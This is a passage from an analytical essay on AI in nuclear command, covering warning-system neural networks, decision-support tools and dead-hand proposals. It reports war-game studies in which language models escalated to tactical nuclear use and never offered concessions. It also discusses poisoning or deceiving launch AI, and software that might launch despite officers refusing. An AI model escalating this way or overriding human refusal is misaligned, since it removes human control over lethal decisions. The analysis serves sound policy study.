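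Her moratorium would ideally include all nine nuclear-armed states. It would last until they agreed on criteria for using neural networks, or until researchers made the networks substantially more reliable and easier to interpret. Besides the shortage of real data, her reasons are that nobody can trace how a network reaches its output, that networks detect things that aren't there with high confidence, and that an enemy could tamper with the training data or design inputs that cause errors. She compares the proposal to the American halt to nuclear testing in 1992, which gave scientists time to develop alternatives such as computer simulation and helped lead to US support for a treaty banning tests.

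A moratorium on neural networks in warning centers would be harder to verify than one on nuclear testing. Instruments in other countries can detect the shaking from an underground test, but nothing comparable would reveal a neural network inside a warning center, and Lin considers agreements of this kind unverifiable. Even so, a state that feared its own false alarms would benefit from a moratorium whether or not its rivals joined.

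Explainability alone is not enough to justify allowing neural networks into early-warning systems. A fully transparent program connected to the NORAD computer in 1979 could have clearly explained its false warning by pointing to data that showed over a thousand missiles. It would still have lacked a second source to check that data against. Keeping neural networks out would leave some dangers in place, however, because Saltini acknowledges that the rules-based systems already in use perform poorly in unpredictable situations.

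The proposal is strongest for software that would declare an attack or merge the sensors' data so thoroughly that nobody could compare one sensor with another. It seems too broad if "critical" systems include a program that labels debris for a radar operator who can still see the original track. Measured error rates and a separate second sensor would protect against that program's mistakes better than an explanation of every label.

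### Changing the forces instead of the software

These judgments assume that a president might launch missiles on warning. If a state gave up that option, the same warning software would be much less dangerous.

In the shared-software example, a double false alarm occurs about once in 27 years. If a president would launch in one such case out of a hundred, which is also an invented figure, the chance of starting a nuclear war this way would be about one in 2,700 each year, or nearly 2 percent over fifty years. With independent sensors, it would be a hundred times smaller. If the president waited until a warhead had exploded, it would be practically zero in both cases, because a false alarm doesn't produce an explosion.

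Wright argues for removing the option to launch on warning from American war plans. In 2015 he calculated that if a Russian attack destroyed all 450 American silo missiles, the United States would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarine missiles. He finds it absurd to suppose that 1,500 warheads would deter Russia but 1,050 would not. Officials objected that taking missiles off alert could set off a race to put them back on alert in a crisis. Wright replies that there would be no such race if war plans no longer included an option that required missiles to be on alert. His argument would be weaker if AI made submarines easier to find, because the silo missiles would then be a more important reserve.

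Removing the missiles would be a more lasting way to reduce the pressure to launch than changing the plans, because a president could reverse a change of plan during a crisis if the missiles were still in their silos and ready to fire. But it would also eliminate whatever the missiles add to deterrence. A leader who expected an attack on the capital might still feel pressure to give an order while he was alive, unless the state had a reliable way to pass his authority to someone else.

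False warnings can be dangerous even if neither side plans to launch on warning. After false warnings in 1979 and 1980, the United States put aircraft in the air and sent bomber crews to their planes. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. AI that raised more alarms, or spread them faster, could start such a chain reaction.

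A state that could wait before responding to a warning could make good use of AI that combined data from all its sensors. Its officers could spend an hour working out why satellite and radar data disagreed, and a wrong answer would probably do little harm. Britain is close to this position because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. A state that plans to launch within minutes has much more reason to want faster warning, but it would have much less time to discover that the warning was wrong.

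## Advice to leaders during a crisis

A president who receives a correct warning still has to decide what to do. Decision support is software that helps with that decision by summarizing the situation, predicting what might happen next or proposing a response. Because a person still gives the order, a government can adopt extensive decision support without breaking a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

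### Why Strategic Command wants it

*How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that General Cotton told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations with little time. As an example, he said at a Washington think tank the next month that if the president told him what he wanted done, Cotton would rather ask for a couple of minutes to prepare options than a couple of hours. He also wanted AI to save terabytes of data that would otherwise be lost, and to speed up work on intelligence and on the status of his own forces. He ruled out anything like the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war by itself.

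Other officers make the same argument. At a panel in March 2025, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and silo missiles, called speed "probably the most critical thing" because there would be so much data to process. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Admiral Correll, Cotton's successor, included AI in the modernization he described at his command's annual symposium.

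Conventional war provides some evidence that such tools save time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help American forces find targets. Twenty people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

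The comparison between conventional and nuclear war is weaker than it looks. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that conventional forces have to find small moving targets and strike repeatedly for weeks, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance.

Cotton's example isn't about a surprise attack either. A president with ten minutes would choose from the black book, since even a new option that took "a couple of minutes" would use up much of his time. Faster drafting would help more in a slower crisis, where it could give advisers and lawyers extra hours to examine the draft, but the president might instead order the strike sooner. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that AI analyses could encourage quicker decisions and so leave leaders with less time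 than before. They recommended comparing AI with other ways of giving leaders more time, such as changes in doctrine or simpler technology, before installing it.

### Four kinds of advice

How well anyone can check decision support depends on what the president asks it to do.

| Kind of advice | Typical question | Can people check it against fact? | Time to check in a missile attack | Time to check in a crisis lasting days |
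|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | What do these 200 reports contain? | Yes, against the reports | Enough for a few claims | Enough for every important claim |
| Forecasting consequences | Where would fallout land? How would the enemy respond? | Partly for physical effects, only afterward for reactions | Almost none | Enough to compare several forecasts |
| Judging intent | Does the enemy's leader mean to attack? | Rarely, and usually too late | Almost none | Enough to look for more clues, but not for proof |
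| Ranking options | Which response is best? | Only whether each option is feasible | Almost none | Enough for advisers to argue about it |

Summaries are the easiest to check. Suppose a briefing makes twelve factual claims, and tracing each one to its source takes two minutes. One officer would need 24 minutes to trace them all, but six officers could do it in four if the software linked every claim to the original passage. If one claim was false and a single officer had time to check only three, chosen at random, he would have a one in four chance of finding it. Checking the claims also wouldn't reveal a report that the summary had left out. Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine didn't alert them, and they call acting on wrong guidance an error of commission.

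An AI summary of American forces is safer than an AI summary of intelligence about the enemy, because an officer can call an American bomber base to check how many aircraft are ready but can't check the enemy's forces that way.

Forecasting the consequences of a strike means predicting both the fallout and the enemy's response. Engineers can test the wind forecasts behind a fallout estimate every day, but the enemy's response depends on what its leaders believe and fear, which can't be tested this way. Software that showed both predictions in one chart could make the predicted response look as reliable as the fallout estimate.

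Judging an enemy's intent is also difficult, and physics can't help. A satellite may show that mobile launchers have left their garages, but an enemy would disperse them whether it planned to attack or feared being attacked. The workshop participants listed predicting an adversary's behavior and estimating what it knows about American forces as risky uses of AI.

Ranking options seems more objective, since software can score them all by the same formula, but the formula usually needs an estimate of intent. Suppose the software compares waiting with striking first, and counts only deaths. A strike would certainly kill one million people and, very generously, would prevent any attack. Waiting would cost ten million lives if the enemy meant to attack and none if it didn't. Striking then scores better whenever:

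chance that the enemy means to attack × 10 million > 1 million

The ranking puts waiting first until the estimated probability reaches 10 percent, then puts the strike first, and nobody could say whether an estimate of 8 percent or 12 percent was right. A president who saw only the ranking might not know that it depended on a guess about the enemy's intentions.

The workshop's presenters similarly worried less about output that people can validate without time pressure than about output designed for a rapid decision, which people can't validate. The same program can produce both. Analysts can check its summaries thoroughly during a week of tension, but a summary is unverified advice if missiles are on their way and nobody has time to open the sources.

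### Language models in war games

In several experiments, language models had to judge intent and choose among options in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) describes war games among invented nations controlled by models. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

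*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China, in which players had no nuclear options. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, and the models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or asked directly what a team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models couldn't reproduce the effect of players' different backgrounds.

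The models in those experiments are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

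Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table shows on how many of those sides the model crossed each threshold.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

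Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. In GPT-5.2's two cases, the model chose a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and simulated accidents then escalated both to all-out war.

AI Frontiers exaggerates the result when it writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". In 95 percent of the games, both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, which includes alerts, posturing and demonstrations. Signaling doesn't require either side to use a weapon. The figures for tactical use are still alarming.

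GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons on only 17 percent of the sides it played in games without a deadline, but did so in every game with one. Payne warns that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. Still, a tool advising a president during a missile attack would have to work under a deadline, and testing it without one could make it look much more restrained than it would be.

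In more than 600 decisions, the models in Payne's games never chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. An AI adviser that never suggests concessions could leave out the best option. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, which such an adviser might not have suggested. But the lack of concessions may partly reflect how Payne set up the games, because they had winners and losers, and in some scenarios he told the models that backing down could cost them their alliances.

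The forecasts in Payne's study show why a good average can be misleading. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale where the highest rung was 1,000. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn. Its assessment treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness, and it predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Before Gemini lost a different game, its assessment mentioned that repeated empty threats might conceal a real attack, but it still forecast only a threat.

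### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, came closer to testing advice. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations, and asked each model to recommend a course of action. About half of the scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis. For these, the model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons. They varied the wording of the scenarios and the state being advised, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

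No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. Together, threats and use ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, with very different results. Part of the difference is that a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. But if it had used one with a probability of 2 percent on each turn, a game of eleven turns, the average length with a deadline, would have included nuclear use only about one time in five:

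1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20

In Payne's games with deadlines, GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons every time. The setting therefore seems to have mattered more than any fixed tendency to favor nuclear weapons. A government can't tell from either result alone how the model would behave in its own command center.

The models often contradicted themselves, too. All five answers were the same for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five in a particular situation. Two officers who each ask it once will get conflicting advice, one nuclear and one not, about a third of the time. An officer who wants support for a threat and asks up to five times has a 67 percent chance of getting it:

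1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

He could then show the president that one answer without mentioning the others.

Consistency alone wouldn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of cases. It also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, so calling it "aggressive" or "restrained" would be too simple.

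Small changes in the question also affected the advice. Averaged over all eight models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of recommendations to North Korea and about 10 percent of those to the United States in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies and the difference may be appropriate. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. A staff officer might well type that the nation's survival was at stake in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

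The list of options also affected the results. When the researchers repeated a small sample of questions with "none of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. The original list offered only cooperation or refusal, so it made the models look less cooperative than they were. The list had less effect on answers about escalation, where models chose "none of the above" in 12 of 64 cases.

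These experiments are good evidence that a language model's advice on nuclear weapons can depend on chance, wording and deadlines, but they don't show that the advice is worse than a human adviser's. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, partly because experts disagree so much. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with experts, but their scenario didn't involve nuclear weapons. A military would also add its own instructions, documents and restrictions to a model, and newer models have since come out. The results are still a reason to test the finished tool repeatedly, with deadlines and different wordings, before anyone relies on it.

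### Whether people would follow bad advice

In a war game between models, bad judgment leads directly to a bad action, but a tool that advises a president can do harm only if it influences him or someone who briefs him.

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that a president would not obey a chatbot. It says that political leaders are confident people who would not give up the most important decision of their lives or follow a machine against their own judgment, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power. This argument is convincing about obedience but less convincing about subtler influence. The same commentary says that leaders under time pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in the early days, before advisers had time to discard them. If software wrote the first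 list of options, even a very self-confident president could end up choosing from a list that left out the best one, and might not know that AI had written it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how AI advice influenced 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design can measure both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

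A May 2025 survey of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, was based on the same experiment. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the original public sample of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgment and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. This suggests that training can help, since cadets study both warfare and the responsible use of AI. But the result might also reflect the kind of people who attend West Point, or the kind of cadets who completed the survey, as 45 percent of those invited did. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference.

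The findings are encouraging for officers who identify aircraft or vehicles, but they are weaker evidence about presidents. The survey took a typical cadet twelve minutes, nobody's life depended on the answers, and each target had a correct identity. A president can't work out from a picture whether an enemy leader is bluffing. Presidents also usually lack a cadet's training in AI.

More accurate software might make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from this bias when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports Scharre's fear that people will stop questioning software that has been accurate in peacetime.

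Telling leaders to ignore machines would not be a safe answer to automation bias, because distrusting a machine can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the American warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

A better experiment for nuclear advice would put experienced officers and former officials through a simulated crisis, some with the AI tool and some without. The researchers would plant errors in some of the tool's summaries and recommendations, set a realistic deadline, and count how often the errors changed a decision. The workshop participants also wanted more research on how people react to the framing and order of options. Until someone does this work, the evidence will come from separate experiments on models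 and on people, and combining their results will take some guesswork.

### Choosing among safeguards

Shanahan proposes disclosing AI's part in an assessment, which is the easiest safeguard to adopt. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends separating human input from machine input as the Pentagon modernizes the command system. A label helps an analyst who has an hour to look up the original report, but a president in a ten-minute conference would learn from it only that AI had helped with the briefing, not whether the briefing was right. He might also dismiss a correct warning because of the label, much as the *Vincennes* crew dismissed a correct identification.

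Leaders would benefit from seeing a dissenting analysis. One way to provide this is to ask a model the same question many times and display all the answers, so that an officer can't pick the one he likes. This would show how much the advice varies, but not whether it is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Different models may also share mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. It would be better to have a person work from the original reports and argue for the most plausible alternative. Two full analyses would take too long in a missile attack, but there would usually be time for one sentence, such as "the radar does not confirm this".

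Someone in the conference should receive reports directly from sensor operators and intelligence officers, before AI has filtered them, and brief the president separately. General Neuman argued at the March 2025 panel that a human has to be in the loop because the output is only as good as the data, and corrupted data might go unnoticed. But a human who sees only the output is no better placed to notice the corruption. Of the safeguards discussed here, this is the only one that reliably helps with errors of omission, since a person who hasn't read the original reports can't know what a summary left out. It is also expensive and hard to maintain, because the team would need regular practice without AI and would have to make sure that a chatbot at another agency hadn't written the original reports.

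Excluding judgments of intent would prevent some errors instead of helping people catch them. It is the right rule for the minutes after a warning, because nobody could check such a judgment before the president acted on it. The rule would be harder to enforce than to write, because assumptions about intent can enter a model's answer even when nobody asks for them. In the small sample where Jensen and colleagues examined the models' explanations, a quarter of the answers that advised China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, though nobody had asked for an assessment of that policy. A tool that ranks options or forecasts an enemy's response will bring in assumptions about intent in the same way, so the rule has to exclude rankings and forecasts too. A summary could report that launchers have left their garages, but it would have to leave out any claim that the enemy is preparing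 to strike, because that is a judgment of intent.

People also often misjudge intent, and some workshop participants thought AI could offset human bias. During a slow crisis, software could provide some of that benefit by listing possible innocent explanations for an enemy's actions, such as a scheduled exercise or a broken communications link, without estimating how likely each one is. Analysts could then investigate them. Poor suggestions would waste some of the analysts' time, but the list might stop a president from treating an exercise as an attack.

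Once missiles appear to be on their way, even that list could be a distraction. AI could still report the status of American forces. It could also find and summarize the passages in recent reports that mention the launch site, and show the original reports beside its summary.

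## Giving a machine the power to launch

A president may rely on software for advice, but nothing launches until he gives an order. Some proposals would have him give that order long before a crisis, or let a machine give it. "Giving AI the launch codes" could mean any of four arrangements with very different risks.

| Arrangement | What a person decides | What the machine determines |
|---|---|---|
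| Machine decision | To switch the system on | Whether to launch, when and at what |
| Preset retaliation | In advance, the conditions for a launch and the response | Whether those conditions now exist |
| Order transmission | To launch, and which plan to use | How the order reaches the crews |
| Autonomous vehicle | To launch the vehicle | Its route, and perhaps its target |

The line between a machine deciding to launch and a machine carrying out preset retaliation is blurred, because it depends on how much interpretation the launch conditions require. Instruments can more or less establish whether three nuclear weapons have exploded on a country's territory, so that condition requires little interpretation. But if the condition were "an attack serious enough to justify destroying the enemy's command posts", the machine would make most of the decision, even though a president had written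 the condition.

### Perimeter

The only automated retaliation system known to outsiders is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1986, according to Hruby and Miller. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them or cut them off before they could order a reply.

Someone first had to activate the system. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article by two American political scientists, lists radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If the sensors detected an explosion, the system checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. Hruby and Miller add that someone could deactivate the system within a set period. The officers could then fire communication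 rockets, which would beam launch codes to the missile silos.

In this version, the machine determines who may launch, and people decide whether to do it. Other accounts leave the people out. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American military educators who want the United States to build its own dead hand, write in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* that a loss of contact with the leadership leads to the launch of Perimeter's code-carrying missiles. They mention neither explosions nor duty officers. The two more detailed accounts both include the officers, so those accounts are probably right, though they may rely on the same few Russian sources.

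It is also unclear what remains of the system. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that it works and has been improved. Hruby and Miller call it the backup to Russia's main command system and say media reports that it uses AI are unconfirmed. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

The officers would be a real safeguard if they could check for themselves whether a war had started, perhaps by calling another base. If they had only a dead communications link and the same sensor readings as the machine, they would have little reason to refuse to launch. Hruby and Miller cite a risk researcher, Anthony Barrett, who suggests that Perimeter could mistake a meteorite strike for an American attack. A meteorite strike would shake the ground and raise the air pressure but not produce a nuclear explosion's radiation, so the risk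 depends largely on whether the system requires matching readings from all its sensors.

Perimeter may also have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. Leaders who trusted it could wait out a suspected attack instead of launching on warning, because they expected retaliation to follow even if they died.

### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. The president would approve responses in advance, and software would detect an attack, choose the appropriate response and direct forces to carry it out. They stressed that this would go well beyond Perimeter, since "the system itself would determine the response" from its own assessment of the incoming threat. The system would also act before anything had exploded, combining preset retaliation with launch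 on warning and losing the main advantage of Perimeter's design.

Lowther and McGiffin base their case on shrinking warning time. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, but missiles cut that to half an hour or less. An engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Other cruise missiles fly so low that radar may not detect them in time. Warning time is shrinking, but automation addresses only part of the problem, because software can't respond to a missile that no sensor has detected. Six minutes is also only enough time to hit nearby targets. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers something like 550 kilometers in that time, enough to reach Washington from a ship in the Atlantic but not the silos in Montana. Lowther and McGiffin themselves write that using AI to help people detect an attack and pick a planned option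 would ease the time problem only "to a small degree".

A short warning also forces a quick reply only if a slower one is impossible, and missiles on hidden submarines would still be available the next day. Lowther and McGiffin list a stronger second-strike force, one able to retaliate after absorbing an attack, as the first alternative to their own idea. They object that it would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike, and would require a radical change to the modernization program, such as putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. The objection about deaths is weak, because automatic retaliation wouldn't stop the missiles already in the air and would at most destroy some that the enemy had not yet fired. The objection about modernization is better, though the submarines already exist. The case for a quick reply would become much stronger if an enemy learned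 to find them.

An attack might also kill the president before he could order retaliation. American law provides a line of succession, starting with the vice president and the Speaker of the House, and airborne command posts can take over from headquarters on the ground. But a successor has to be alive, know he is in charge and prove it over a damaged network. That could take hours, though submarines can wait that long to launch.

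Hruby and Miller describe another solution, which James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, calls "decide under attack". While missiles appeared to be in flight, the president would say what he wanted done if nuclear explosions began and he died. Nobody would carry out the order until several explosions had been confirmed and some hours had passed. This would meet the need Perimeter was built for without relying on a machine to judge a warning. It would be less useful to a state with few weapons and poor communications, and Hruby and Miller think such a state might choose automation.

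The next premise is that certain retaliation deters. Lowther and McGiffin argue that an enemy must believe the United States will detect a launch and answer it. But deterrence rarely needs complete certainty. For an enemy that simply weighs costs and benefits, an attack makes sense only if:

gain from attacking > chance of retaliation × loss from retaliation

If the harm from retaliation would be 50 times what the enemy could gain by attacking, any chance of retaliation above 2 percent is enough to deter it, and raising that chance from 95 to 100 percent adds almost nothing to deterrence. Automation could matter more if the enemy thought it could destroy nearly all the missiles or prevent anyone from ordering their launch.

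An automatic system also deters only if the adversary knows about it. In their follow-up, Lowther and McGiffin suggest that the president could switch the system from manual to automatic during a crisis and notify the adversary. The adversary might respond by dispersing its launchers and putting its bombers in the air. The sensors would then be picking up the most unusual activity just when no person could correct the system.

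Finally, the machine has to be reliable enough. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged in 2019 that AI had failed many times and that nobody can train a system on repeated nuclear wars. Their follow-up proposes having several algorithms of different design assess the same data, with a person stepping in unless they all agree. This would catch errors that the algorithms make independently, but not false data that reaches all of them, like the simulated attack on NORAD's screens in 1979. Calling in a person to settle disagreements makes sense in manual mode, but automatic mode is meant to launch when nobody has time to answer or nobody is left alive.

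Lowther and McGiffin also point out that none of the about three dozen accidents with American nuclear weapons since 1950 caused a nuclear detonation, because the weapons had redundant safety features. This is a good argument for redundancy, but those features only have to prevent a detonation. An automatic launcher has to do nothing on thousands of ordinary days and then act within minutes on one day that nobody can rehearse realistically. It has to meet both the "always" and "never" requirements without a person to resolve the conflict between them.

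An opponent could also deceive the system. AI Frontiers argues that an AI trusted with nuclear decisions would have to withstand deliberate manipulation of its inputs, which has historically proved very difficult. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a third party could hack such a system to start a war between its enemies, or that an attacker could disable it before striking. Deception might not require hacking. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, the software matches an attack to the closest scenario the president has considered. Suppose the president chose a massive response to an attack on the silos and a small one to a single explosion at sea. An enemy who learned or guessed these choices could design an attack to resemble the scenario with the milder response. If an attack was unlike anything the president had considered, the software would still choose the closest scenario, which might be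 a very poor match.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* adds an objection that applies even if the machine makes no errors. Lin writes that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a role in these decisions, and that people who don't really fear nuclear war are probably not the best ones to make them. He leaves open whether computers might one day have such traits. Suppose a president learned that an attack had come from a rebellious commander, and that the enemy's government was trying to stop him. The president might decide that killing millions of people would achieve nothing. A supporter of automatic retaliation would see this possible change of mind as a weakness, since an enemy might count on it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a country should still carry out a threat meant to prevent war after the threat has failed. Hruby and Miller side with human judgment,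 and find it hard to see why a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed.

The follow-up says that presidents don't take part in nuclear command exercises, and suggests that a new president go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose responses. This part of the proposal could improve decisions in a crisis even if the president's choices never went into a computer.

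### Has anyone seriously proposed it?

Lin wrote in 2025 that no serious proposal had emerged to entrust a computer with the decision to launch. The obvious counterexample is the 2019 essay *America Needs a Dead Hand*, which the Air Force's own Air University carried on its website. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described it as a proposal to give AI control over the launch button. Hruby and Miller cite the essay as one reason states won't fully dismiss automatic retaliation. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, took it seriously enough to reply within a month, arguing that an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue".

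Although Lin could answer that the essay was tentative, the follow-up five years later concluded that America needs a dead hand "more than ever". The original essay said the United States "may need" such a system, set out three alternatives, and said choosing among them was not its main concern.

He could also say, as Lowther and McGiffin do, that the president would still make the decision, only earlier. They say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. Yet in automatic mode the system would detect an attack, match it to a response and authorize the launch, without anyone acting after the warning. The president would have chosen the response in advance, but the machine would decide whether an attack had come, and in a false alarm that decision would start the war.

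Lin's sentence therefore seems too strong, though it holds up much better if "serious" means that a government has taken up the idea. Shanahan sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Even Scharre's opponent in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, who thought AI suitable for almost the entire command system, made an exception for automated authority to release nuclear weapons without human supervision.

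### Automation as a threat

Lowther and McGiffin want automation to deter an attack on the United States, but an aggressor could use it too. A threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A computer takes no account of retaliation unless someone programs it to. In *Out of the Loop Again*, a preprint of their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked whether having a machine carry out the threat would make it more effective.

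British participants in the experiment read a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, AI will launch the nuclear attack automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

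Each member of the public read only one version. The members of parliament read both, in random order, because there were so few of them. The second public survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, since a real system might let someone override the computer.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of parliament, October 2024 (117) |
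|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO acts | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| People are less willing for Britain to act | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental use seems more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant effect |

In the first survey, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed military action when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it wasn't. Automation had no significant effect on how threatening Russia seemed or on support for military spending, so it had fewer drawbacks for the aggressor than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected.

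The politicians were less willing to act against an automated threat, even though they didn't think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

The public's fear of accidents could also weaken the threat, which should work by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO acted, and the perceived chance of accidental use by about 13 points if it didn't. If people had compared those two risks directly, automation would have given them no extra reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might also encourage people to give in. This is possible, especially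 if giving in would persuade Russia to turn the system off.

A real aggressor would also have to convince its enemies that the system was on, since intelligence agencies probably wouldn't confirm it as clearly as in the story. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest" and think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. They also point out that a state could bluff. The experiment is good evidence that automation can change what people say about a hypothetical threat, but it doesn't show that a government would abandon an ally, or what would happen if both sides automated their threats and neither could turn back.

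### Sending an order faster

AI could transmit a president's launch order without any role in the decision. Lin expects only a marginal benefit from speeding up the step between order and launch, and the American timeline may explain why. Sending the order and firing the silo missiles can take as little as three minutes, so halving that would save 90 seconds out of a warning time of perhaps 30 minutes. Those 90 seconds hardly matter for a submarine that can retaliate hours later. Crews also spend much of the three minutes on checks against an unauthorized launch, so any large saving would mean removing some of those checks.

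A better reason to use AI is to get the order through at all. Lowther and McGiffin explain that leaders have a full range of communications, the "thick line", before an attack, but may have only a much weaker "thin line" afterward. Rerouting software could search the surviving links for a working path. If the software altered the encrypted order by mistake, the codes probably wouldn't match and the crews would reject the order. The more likely failure is that a valid order would not arrive.

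The lost order might be one to end an attack, since force direction includes such orders and bombers can turn back. If a president called off a strike after learning that the warning was false, software that had delivered the launch order but delayed the cancellation could cause a war. Engineers would need to test the software on cancellations as thoroughly as on launch orders.

Hruby and Miller also imagine AI that controls the sequence and timing of a launch and serves as a backup if people in the chain do something unexpected. That would be far more dangerous than using AI to choose a route. The unexpected action might be two officers refusing to turn their keys because the order made no sense to them. Software that launched the missile anyway would do more than transmit an order. A safer design would let the software choose the route but give it no codes and no means of launching anything.

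### Weapons that steer themselves

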